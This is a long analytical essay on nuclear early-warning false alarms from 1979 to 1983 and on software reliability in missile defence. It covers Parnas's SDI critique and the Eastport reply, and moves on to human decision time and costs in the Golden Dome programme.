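Four American command posts watched for missiles in 1980. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The third was in the Pentagon, and the fourth, its backup, was in Maryland.

When something looked suspicious, the duty officers at these posts held a Missile Display Conference by telephone. The next stage was a Threat Assessment Conference with senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the last was a Missile Attack Conference with the president.

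All four posts received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which sent its results to the other three posts. So an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's count of submarine-launched missiles with the data SAC received directly from the sensors.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the screen in Maryland showed 9,000. NORAD began investigating, but nobody ordered an alert. The table gives the events of 3 June in Washington time. It combines a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980); Hart and Goldwater's Senate report; and a memorandum from Brown to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). The sources differ by a minute or so on some times.

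| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles. The count starts to rise 18 seconds later and quickly reaches 200. SAC telephones NORAD, whose officers see no launches. |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends crews to their bombers and tanker aircraft and tells them to start the engines. |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen clears, and NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile. SAC tells the crews to stop the engines but stay on board. |
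| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appear, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
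| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends. |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off near Washington, according to a fact sheet forwarded by Carter's national security adviser (Brzezinski, 1980). The senior watch officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

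Brzezinski later recalled a telephone call at 3 a.m. reporting a huge Soviet attack. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. The National Security Archive dates this call to 9 November 1979, but the test that day began at 10:50 a.m. Washington time. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, places the call on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better.

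### Twos where zeros belonged

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. One of the NORAD minicomputers that formatted the messages had a faulty 46-cent chip, which changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2, which fits a failed chip well. That wrong bit does not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May, because 9 ends in 1001 and differs from 0 in two other bits. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. The chip was probably the cause, but the engineers never found out exactly how it had failed.

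NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed correct. Brown's August memorandum, *False Alerts* (Department of Defense, 1980), points out that the people best able to judge the data therefore could not see what they were sending to the other command posts. They had assumed that those posts saw the same numbers they did.

The system had error checks, but the computers removed them and added new ones as each message moved from one machine to the next. A check only detects errors that happen after a machine has calculated it. If a chip turns 000 into 200 and the next machine calculates a check for 200, the wrong message passes the check.

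The checks were also too simple. A common one, the parity check, adds a bit to make the number of 1s even. One wrong bit makes the count odd and reveals the error, but two wrong bits make it even again, so the check misses them. Brown wanted NORAD to install a stronger method called a cyclic redundancy code. The sender treats the whole message as a number, divides it by a fixed number and sends the remainder with it. For example, in decimal with a divisor of 97, the message 000 has a remainder of 0. If it arrives as 200, the receiver calculates a remainder of 6 instead of 0 and rejects it. Real codes do the same sort of division in binary and catch nearly all bursts of errors.

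NORAD also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left out. New monitors set off an alarm at NORAD whenever a real warning message left the building. Brown thought that a working chip, better checks or a way to see the outgoing messages would each have prevented the false alerts or ended them sooner.

These changes had not been made by 6 June, when false warnings appeared again. NORAD had returned its computers to their setup of three days earlier to try to reproduce the fault, and had installed a program meant to catch it. That afternoon SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed six and Maryland's showed 2,020. The program did not catch the error in time, and crews again started their engines. This time the duty officers held a Missile Display Conference but did not escalate further.

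### Why did the crews start their engines?

On both days, officers at SAC could see that the sensors had detected nothing. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that it was probably a false alarm. They sent the crews to their aircraft anyway because the procedure required it.

*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains why bomber crews had to get ready at any warning, however unlikely it was to be real. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, where missiles could not destroy them, but by 1980 the bombers waited on the ground.

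Officials could have only minutes to respond to a warning. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon (Odom, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the conference call and told Brzezinski afterwards that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The radar had in fact detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

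The procedure makes sense if a needless engine start costs very little compared with losing the bombers. It is worth starting the engines when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the attack is real, L is the loss if the bombers are caught on the ground, and c is the cost of a needless start. If L is a million times c, the crews should start whenever p is above one in a million. An officer could be 99.99 per cent sure that the alarm was false and still be right to send them.

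This calculation assumes that the alert has no effect on the other side. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own. One official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger".

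After 6 June the military stopped letting SAC ready its bombers on NORAD's numbers alone. SAC now had to wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the numbers or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Waiting makes needless alerts rarer, but crews might lose some time in a real attack.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, alarms at Serpukhov-15, a bunker where Soviet officers monitored their warning satellites, indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The satellite system was new, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached a satellite at an angle that led the software to identify it as the glow of rocket exhausts.

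Petrov had to report to his superiors before he could get confirmation. He judged the alarm false because he expected a real American first strike to be massive, according to the Commonplace Facts blog post *nuclear war false alarms* (2015).

To put Petrov's reasoning in numbers, suppose one real attack in a thousand would begin with only five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a malfunction, relative to an attack, by 500. But the argument depends on what the officer expects an attack to look like. An attacker might start with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. The same reasoning would also have misled an American officer in 1979 or 1980, when the screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Those officers relied on the sensor displays, which were empty. Petrov could not yet expect any help from ground radars,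 because missiles from America would have been below the radars' horizon for many minutes.

Petrov's job was to assess and report the warning, and others would have decided whether to launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore probably goes too far in stating that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. Still, if he had reported the attack as real, the report would have arrived at a dangerous time. An American intelligence review later concluded that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

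### Why nearly every alarm is false

Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 78 about possible threats to North America. None of the 78 involved an actual attack. Even a very good detector would produce many false alarms, so these figures do not by themselves show that the detector was bad.

If the warning system has to decide every ten seconds whether an attack has begun, it makes about 3.15 million decisions a year. If 78 of them are wrong, the system is right 99.9975 per cent of the time.

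Now suppose that the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 per cent and that the system would certainly detect it. In an average year there are 0.01 real alarms and 78 false ones. By Bayes' rule, which also governs the search for a warhead among decoys, the probability that a given alarm is real is

0.01 / (0.01 + 78) = 0.00013

or about one in 7,800. The system cannot raise this figure by detecting attacks better, because it already detects all of them. Only fewer false alarms would help. With one false alarm a year instead of 78, an alarm would still be real only about once in a hundred times.

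The same signal is more likely to be real in a crisis. If officers think there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that day, and the system produces an average of 0.2 false alarms a day, the probability that the signal is real is about one in 22. Officers should therefore take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, which also makes a false one more dangerous. This supports Wright's concern about what might have happened if the chip had failed during a confrontation.

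Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this.

### Two sensors and one launch

The strongest safeguard against false alarms is to confirm a warning with both infrared satellites and radars, which rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud can fool a satellite but produces no radar echo, and the moon produces an echo but has no rocket plume for a satellite to detect.

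Suppose that a radar would confirm every real attack but only one in 10,000 of the satellites' false alarms. Its confirmation would raise the odds of a real attack from 1:7,800 to 10,000:7,800, a probability of 56 per cent. A second sensor can therefore make a nearly worthless alarm worth taking seriously, although an attack is still not certain when both sensors report one.

Agreement between warnings is strong evidence of an attack only if their errors are independent. In June 1980, false warnings reached three command posts through the same minicomputer, which had a faulty chip, so three alarming screens were no better evidence than one. Officers noticed the fault partly because the numbers on the screens disagreed. If the chip had sent the same plausible number everywhere, they would have had one less reason to doubt the warnings.

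Two sensors can also correctly confirm a launch that is not an attack. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in an exercise. One seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States, which led to a Threat Assessment Conference. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the tests were spread evenly, about one computer error in 320 would begin within half an hour after a test launch, and officers checking the sensors would find that a missile had taken off.

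GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that false reports had continued despite these safeguards and NORAD's work on the causes. NORAD's computers and those of other commands still processed data differently.

### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines had produced false information in June 1980, but that "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. Every command post had recognised the error within minutes, and launching an attack would have required many further steps by senior leaders.

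Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has reconstructed the same events and is less reassured. He thinks having a human in the loop guarantees nothing. Officers who could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. NORAD told the others several times that there was no attack, yet the duty officer called a more senior conference ten minutes after the first. The senators said this was done to make sure everyone knew the alarm was false, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous. He grants that starting the engines on 3 June was arguably reversible and not escalatory in itself, but he sees little excuse for doing it again on 6 June, when the officers already knew that the system was producing false warnings.

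Podvig traces this behaviour to procedures designed for a Soviet attack that might come at any minute. The officers had checklists for an attack but none for a machine they did not trust. He expects the problem to be harder if an AI program produces the assessment and nobody at NORAD can explain it over the telephone.

The senators and Podvig applied different standards. The senators asked whether anybody did something irreversible, which nobody did, while Podvig asked whether people corrected the machine as soon as they had the evidence, and they did not. The June alarms were also an easy test, because there was no crisis, the sensor data contradicted the screens, and one screen showed missiles that had supposedly already exploded on American soil.

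From January 1979 to June 1980, officers assessed 147 possible threats and never mistook one for a real attack, but this record does not settle how reliable their judgement was. At 95 per cent confidence, 147 cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to 2 per cent. Most of those cases were also much easier to judge than the ones that would matter.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the error on 3 June, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy able to put such data into the system might succeed without convincing anyone that they were real, by keeping the officers searching for a computer fault while the missiles were in the air.

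## Can the software be trusted if it cannot be tested in a real attack?

NORAD's warning computers ran day and night, so their faults appeared in peacetime, when engineers had time to look for them. But much of the software in a missile defence system performs its main task only during an attack, and its worst faults can stay hidden until then.

Safeguard already had this problem. Its software, which often broke when engineers changed it, contained 735,000 real-time instructions, 580,000 statements of support software, and 830,000 instructions for installation and maintenance, according to Davis and Couch.

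A monitoring unit could detect a failed hardware component and switch in a spare within about one second. But the switch stopped the entire battle program, which then took 10 to 20 seconds to restart. In a terminal engagement of around 30 seconds, a 20-second restart would leave about 10 seconds, all of which a Sprint interceptor could need to reach its target.

A spare processor helps only if the hardware has failed. If the program contains an error, the spare runs the same program and makes the same error. Safeguard's designers had no method for containing such errors, although the need for one became clear during the project.

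### Parnas's argument

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defending the whole country, partly with weapons in orbit. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that SDI's managers asked nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to study the computing the programme would need. One of them, David Parnas, was a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

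Parnas starts by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate what happens in between. In software, changing one bit can send the program down a completely different path. To be sure of finding every error, testers would have to try every combination of conditions, and there are far too many. Sixty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion billion combinations. A computer testing a billion per second would need over 36 years to try them all, and one a thousand times as fast could cover only about ten more conditions in the same time.

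People can use ordinary software despite this because programmers test it, release it, and correct it as users find errors. Parnas argued that a defence against a nuclear attack could not go through this process:

1. Nobody can write a reliable specification. The software has to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy chooses and can change on the day of battle.
2. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions, because that would take a large nuclear attack.
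3. Nobody can repair the program while it is in use. Programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to correct software, and crews in Vietnam had left debugging notes on the walls of their computer trucks, but a nuclear attack might last only an hour or so.
4. Therefore nobody can be confident that the software will work the first time the country needs it.

Other conditions made the task harder. The attack would destroy some of the computers and links, and the designers could not know which. The program would have to meet strict deadlines, but its workload would depend on how many objects the enemy launched, so engineers could not prepare a schedule for the worst case. It would also be larger than any previous software project, although Parnas did not base his argument on its size.

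A system that nobody can test might still work, and Parnas did not claim to know that it would fail. But a president who could not be confident in it would have to keep treating the enemy's missiles as a threat, so the missiles would not be obsolete.

### How computing experts came to be heard

Computer scientists had given similar warnings in the late 1960s, when the United States was debating an earlier missile defence, but officials had easily dismissed them as pessimists. By the 1980s, however, computing had gained standing as a science, according to *Who Speaks For Science?*, a Science Codex summary of work by Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of science and technology. Computing experts had mathematical models for analysing systems they had not built themselves, and the Defense Department had begun to put them on its advisory panels. When Parnas resigned from one of these panels,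 the *New York Times* reported it on its front page.

Physicists had long dominated the debate. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton argues that they gained authority by calculating what an idealised system could do, whereas computing experts analysed complicated, faulty systems and appealed to common sense. Anyone who had seen a computer crash could follow the computing experts' argument. Cimbala (2014), reviewing Slayton's book in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, notes her finding that software had been the main computing challenge since the Pentagon's first studies of SDI.

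### The panel's reply

The remaining members of Parnas's panel answered him in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985). They agreed that software of this size would always contain errors and that only a war could test the complete system. They also thought that the designs contractors had shown them needed overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. But they concluded that engineers could build workable software within several years if they designed the whole defence around it.

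The panel's main proposal was to make the parts depend less on one another. In a tightly coordinated defence, a central program assigns every weapon to a target. In a loosely coordinated one, each group of satellites chooses its own targets from what it can detect, so two groups sometimes fire at the same missile. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would take about 20 per cent more shots in the boost phase than perfect coordination. The panel thought the extra shots were worthwhile because a country can buy more interceptors, but more money won't help if the program is too complicated to write.

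Independent parts are also easier to test. If a type of nuclear missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of the others to do so in a war, because a fault in one missile does not normally cause a fault in another. The panel wanted to estimate the reliability of defensive satellites in the same way.

Loose coupling also limits the damage from a software error. Suppose a defence has 100 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing because of such an error. On average 95 groups work, and the chance that more than ten fail is only about 1 per cent. If one central program with the same 5 per cent chance of failing controls everything, the average strength is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the defence stops nothing.

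This advantage disappears if all 100 groups run the same program and one event triggers the same error in all of them. The panel expected different manufacturers to supply different groups, which would make shared programming errors less likely. Using different manufacturers would not help much if they all worked from the same wrong description of Soviet decoys.

The panel recommended simulation for what could not be tested directly. Engineers would run the real battle software against many simulated attacks and, once the satellites were in orbit, feed them simulated data. Several teams would build separate simulators and compare the results. The panel thought that simulation, done with unprecedented thoroughness, could largely but not completely replace traditional tests. Simulation would have to replace them for at least one important task that needed coordination over long distances, which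 was sharing out midcourse targets so that no area received too many warheads.

### Which premises do the replies meet?

| Parnas's premise | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's behaviour is unknown | Build a system that easily accepts new sensors and programs | Changes come after a surprise, which may be too late |
| No realistic test is possible | Test independent groups separately and simulate the rest | Groups may share errors, and a simulation may share the designers' wrong assumptions |
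| There is no time for repairs | Let the other groups carry on when some fail | Nothing carries on if the same error stops them all |

The replies are strongest on repairs, partly successful on testing, and weak on the unknown enemy. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute, is harsher. It examines a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the panel. In Bowyer's summary, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system, and Seitz answered that engineers could build it. The summary is a little unfair to the panel's written report, which discusses testing at length, but Bowyer is right that Seitz did not refute the argument.

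The two sides also judged different defences. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally. The panel did not expect the early systems to be nearly perfect and thought they would be useful if they made a Soviet planner unsure of success. A defence that could stop 900 of 1,000 warheads would fail by Reagan's standard, because the remaining 100 could still destroy a country. It might succeed by the panel's standard if the planner could not predict which 100 would get through and decided not to attack.

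Congress asked its own advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, for an opinion, and both Parnas and Seitz served on the study's advisory panel. The office's *SDI* (1988) called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it is difficult to test realistically. The report also concluded that the defence would probably fail catastrophically the first time it was used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* replied that critics wrongly imagined one huge program in one command centre, when many small computers could run separate programs. This repeats the Eastport argument and has the same weakness if the separate programs share a mistake.

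### What use in war can prove

Some critics think Parnas set too high a standard. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, argues that software is usually among the most dependable parts of an engineering project once people have real experience of using it, meaning that it responds consistently to the same inputs. This fairly describes much mature software, but it gives very little reason to trust a defence against intercontinental missiles, because nobody has used one in a war. Halpern also concedes that revising a program makes it as unreliable as it was before release, and missile defences need frequent revision.

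In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Slayton gives an example of how a small change in conditions can expose a software error. In 2007 six American F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii towards Japan, and their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The weather was clear, so the pilots could follow their tanker aircraft home. Programmers fixed the error within 48 hours, but they would not have that long during a missile attack.

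Patriot hit all six of its targets on the test range before the 1991 Gulf War. In the war, Iraqi Scuds broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and flew in corkscrews. Slayton, citing a disputed analysis of video recordings, writes that Patriot missed at least 28 of 29. The clock error at Dhahran appeared only because the battery had run for days. Tests rarely reveal faults of this kind because crews usually know to within a few hours when the target will come.

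Since then Patriot and Iron Dome have faced many real attacks, and their programmers have had years to correct what went wrong, so Parnas's premise about testing is now much weaker for these short-range systems. His premise about the enemy still applies, because Russian missiles began to manoeuvre in 2025 and made Patriot's task harder again. Slayton accepts that the newer Patriot proved itself against one set of targets in 2003, but thinks this gives no assurance about a different set.

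She also describes a result that weakens the Eastport panel's case for judging the whole system from tests of its parts. In the first American test to combine several missile defences, including the Navy's Aegis and the Army's THAAD, the defences hit their targets, but some of the computers and communications did not work together properly. Each system had already passed its own tests. The panel could reply that it had recommended fewer connections for this reason, but American programmes have since added more. IBCS, for example, lets a launcher fire on data from a distant radar, which makes the battery harder to blind but gives its software more ways to fail.

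A smaller threat makes the problem easier. SDI had to deal with tens of thousands of objects, whereas later American plans assumed a handful of warheads. Bowyer suggests that a defence could then have enough spare capacity to work even if some parts failed. But spare capacity does not help if the specification is wrong. He cites a team that reviewed software for telling warheads from decoys after an engineer at the contractor TRW alleged fraud. The team found that the software worked properly, provided the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was right.

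### A million simulated battles

Simulation has gained most from faster computers. If one processor takes a minute to simulate a half-hour battle, a thousand processors can simulate 1.44 million battles a day. If the defence software passes them all, its failure rate in such battles is below about one in 480,000, at 95 per cent confidence. No programme of flight tests could establish a rate that low, since it takes about 300 successful tests in a row to show even that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

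The calculation applies only to battles like the simulated ones. If the simulated decoys cool faster than real ones would, they do so in all 1.44 million battles, and running more battles will not reveal the mistake. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulation is wrong in a way that would defeat the defence, nobody can be more than 95 per cent confident in the result, however many simulated battles the software wins.

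Engineers therefore have to check a simulation against real flights, which is difficult. The Pentagon's testing office has refused to accept the ballistic-missile simulation for the Army's new Patriot radar. The problem is worse for intercontinental missiles, because flight tests without complex countermeasures give engineers nothing to compare the simulated countermeasures with.

### Can a proof replace a test?

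Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It covers every possible input, even when there are too many combinations to test. Parnas dismissed formal verification in 1985 partly because the programs in the proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines long. But in 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. AI can now do much of the work of writing such proofs.

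Parnas's other objection, that the specification may be wrong, still stands. A proof shows only that the program does what the specification requires. An attempt to prove that Patriot's range gate would stay on target for 100 hours would have failed and exposed the clock error. But if the designers had specified only eight hours, closer to the use they expected, the proof would have succeeded despite the error.

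Engineers can write exact specifications for many components of a missile defence. They can then prove that two parts of a program never overwrite each other's data, that an urgent task always finishes within its deadline under a stated load, or that a launcher cannot fire without a valid authorisation. But no such proof can show that an object is a warhead, because that depends on what the enemy has built. Proofs about failures also depend on what the enemy does. For example, a program may be correct as long as no more than two of its seven computers fail, but an attacker may destroy three.

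### Programs written or trained by machines

In 1985 Parnas expected "automatic programming" to remain little more than a name for better programming languages. AI now does more than he expected, writing working programs from descriptions in ordinary English. This makes software easier to test, rewrite and repair between attacks. It could also make diversity practical, the panel's idea of using several different programs for the same job. But programs written from the same description of the enemy can all be wrong about the same decoy. Parnas likewise thought automatic programming would not help when nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust.

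Neural networks are harder to inspect than conventional programs, in which an engineer can find the line that rejects an object as debris and check the rule. Training spreads a network's behaviour over thousands or millions of numbers, so no single line contains the rule. Engineers can measure how often the network is right on a set of examples, but for enemy warheads these examples are mostly simulated. Retraining can change its answers even on objects it used to classify correctly, so engineers have to repeat the tests each time.

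A conventional program can limit the damage from a neural network's mistakes. For instance, it could prevent the network from dropping any track heading for a city, however the network classifies the object. This makes the system less likely to ignore a real warhead, which is the worst error, but it uses more interceptors on decoys.

Better records would also help. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 commentary on automated decisions in space, points out that logs usually record what a system did but not which alternatives it considered. It proposes storing the system's observations and confidence level, the options with their scores, and the model version. Such records would come too late to help in a real attack, but after a simulated battle or a flight test, engineers could use them to tell whether a success came from sound reasoning or from luck.

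### The first large Golden Dome tests

In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, the planned American shield, revealed that it had been through its first large tests. He called them very promising but disclosed little else, except that one had taken place in June at White Sands in New Mexico. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, explained their purpose later in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The two tests, which companies were invited to watch, were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to strain the test ranges more than ever before.

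In the remarks DefenseScoop reported, neither general gave the number or type of targets, the results, or the software's faults, so the public cannot judge how well it performed. Testing the software this early is still clearly better than the approach of the SDI contractors, who, in the Eastport panel's view, had treated software as something they could add at the end. Gibson said the programme wanted to "learn where failure is" and planned larger, more complex tests over the following year, if Congress provided the money.

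He also said the design was based on "disaggregation", which means spreading the work over many separate parts. That resembles what the Eastport panel recommended, but the panel's argument holds only if each part can still work alone. Testers could check this by cutting the links during a simulated attack and counting how many targets the parts still hit. Neither general said whether the 2026 tests had included such a trial.

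## Can a person still decide when there are only minutes or seconds?

An officer's decision takes time that the interceptor could spend flying. If an interceptor has 15 minutes to reach a warhead coasting through space, a ten-second decision reduces its range by about 1 per cent. In the boost phase, while the attacking missile's rocket is still burning, the same ten seconds can reduce it by 8 per cent. The argument for leaving people out of the decision is strongest in this phase, when the United States now plans to attack missiles from orbit.

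### A time budget for the boost phase

Wright works out a budget for intercepting a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes:

| Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | Warning satellites can reliably detect the missile, now about 7 km up |
| 45 | The computer has a rough track and a first estimate of where to intercept |
| 75 | The interceptor leaves its orbit, if people get 30 seconds to decide |
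| 175 | Last useful moment to hit the missile |
| 180 | The engine burns out |

The hit has to come several seconds before burnout because a missile that loses its engine only slightly early still flies most of the way. A missile with a range of 10,000 km that loses its engine four seconds early can still fly about 8,000 km, far enough to reach the north-western United States from North Korea. Protecting Alaska as well would mean hitting the missile about 12 seconds before burnout, which shortens the time available by another seven seconds.

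If the computer fires at 45 seconds, the interceptor has 130 seconds to fly. Waiting past that point for a decision shortens the flight time by the length of the wait.

### What ten seconds cost

Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km per second. If an officer decides in ten seconds, the interceptor has 120 seconds left and can reach a missile 480 km away. If the officer takes 20 seconds, it has 110 seconds and can reach only 440 km. Each interceptor covers a circle, and the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the number needed to cover the same region rises by a factor of

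(480 / 440)² = 1.19

or about 19 per cent.

| Time to decide | Flight time | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 130 seconds | 520 km | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 120 seconds | 480 km | 117% |
| 20 seconds | 110 seconds | 440 km | 140% |
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 400 km | 169% |

A real interceptor needs time to accelerate. At 15 g, the acceleration Wright assumes, it takes 27 seconds to reach 4 km per second, which shortens its reach by about 54 km. This raises the 19 per cent figure to 22 per cent.

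The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed a constellation of up to 2,000 interceptor satellites, at roughly $10 million each. Allowing the first ten seconds for a decision would require about 350 more satellites, which would cost $3.5 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last only four or five years, so supplying and replacing those extra satellites would cost roughly $14 billion to $17 billion over 20 years. Wright thinks working satellites would have to be much heavier than the proposed ones, which would probably raise the price.

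Designers could also keep the number of satellites the same and make each interceptor faster. In Wright's version of the constellation with 2,000 evenly spaced satellites, an interceptor has to reach about 510 km. Without decision time, it needs a speed of 4.4 km per second, and the satellite weighs 855 kg. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the required speed to 6.6 km per second and the satellite's weight to 2,490 kg. A rocket's mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to reach, because it must also accelerate the fuel it will burn later.

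Booz Allen originally described satellites in groups of five, with wider gaps between the groups. An interceptor would then have to reach 955 km, and with 30 seconds of decision time it could not. Even if it accelerated at 15 g for the whole 100 seconds, it would cover only

½ × 0.147 × 100² = 735 km

where 0.147 is 15 g in km per second squared. Without decision time it could get there, but each satellite would weigh nearly 20 tonnes.

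These figures overstate what the defence loses by waiting for an officer, because a computer should not fire at 45 seconds either. Between 30 and 45 seconds the missile travels less than 10 km, which shows very little about its type or destination. Only a few interceptors are within reach at any moment, and the defence could waste one on a missile that threatens nobody. An interceptor that leaves too early also needs more fuel to correct its course. By 75 seconds the missile has covered about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which reveals whether it uses solid or liquid fuel. Booz Allen's presenters seemed to argue that tracking with AI would allow very early shots, but Wright doubts that this would be a good strategy even if possible.

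Part of the officer's decision time therefore adds no delay. If a computer would wait until 65 seconds for better data, an officer who watches the same data and decides at 70 seconds adds five seconds, not 25. But the most useful evidence arrives last, so the officer has to absorb it very quickly.

An attacker can also shorten the time available until it no longer matters who decides. According to Pentagon studies that Wright cites, designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. If a missile burned for 60 seconds, an interceptor fired 45 seconds into the burn would have ten seconds to fly and could reach 40 km.

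### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the shield now called Golden Dome in January 2025, including interceptors in space that could attack missiles in the boost phase. The older American defence was designed for a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Golden Dome is also meant to defend against Russia and China, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026), a statement to the US Senate by General Guetlein, the programme's director.

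The programme's command-and-control software has to connect radars, satellites and interceptors that different services bought separately. Guetlein calls it a "glue layer" on top of the systems that already direct individual weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Six companies were working on it in January 2026, and by August DefenseScoop reported a consortium of nine. Guetlein wanted the layer ready by summer 2026 and interceptors connected to it a year later. The Pentagon aims for a first working capability by summer 2028 and the complete system in 2035.

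The Pentagon has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the software will make. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, has talked of AI that will "rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. This implies that a person will choose, but an officer with ten seconds and a ranked list will usually choose the top option.

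Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The different periods explain only part of the gap. Spread evenly, Guetlein's official figure is about $18 billion a year and the budget office's independent one is $60 billion. Senators who draft the defence budget have asked for a new independent estimate.

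Golden Dome's funding for 2027 was still unsettled in early December 2026. The Pentagon had asked for about $17.5 billion, but wanted all except $398 million of it through a separate budget bill that Congress may never pass. The Senate's draft would instead add $9.4 billion to the ordinary defence budget. A stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December, with no new money for Golden Dome. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that on 23 November the White House asked Congress to put $5 billion into the next stopgap and warned that production could not continue without it. A week earlier, Holmes had said that the programme was "not concerned" about the stopgap. She may have meant contracts already signed, for which Congress had provided more than $22 billion.

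### Why leave people out?

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence for research and engineering, thinks Golden Dome's battle management system must make decisions without any human input. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that her reason is how little time massed attacks and hypersonic salvos allow.

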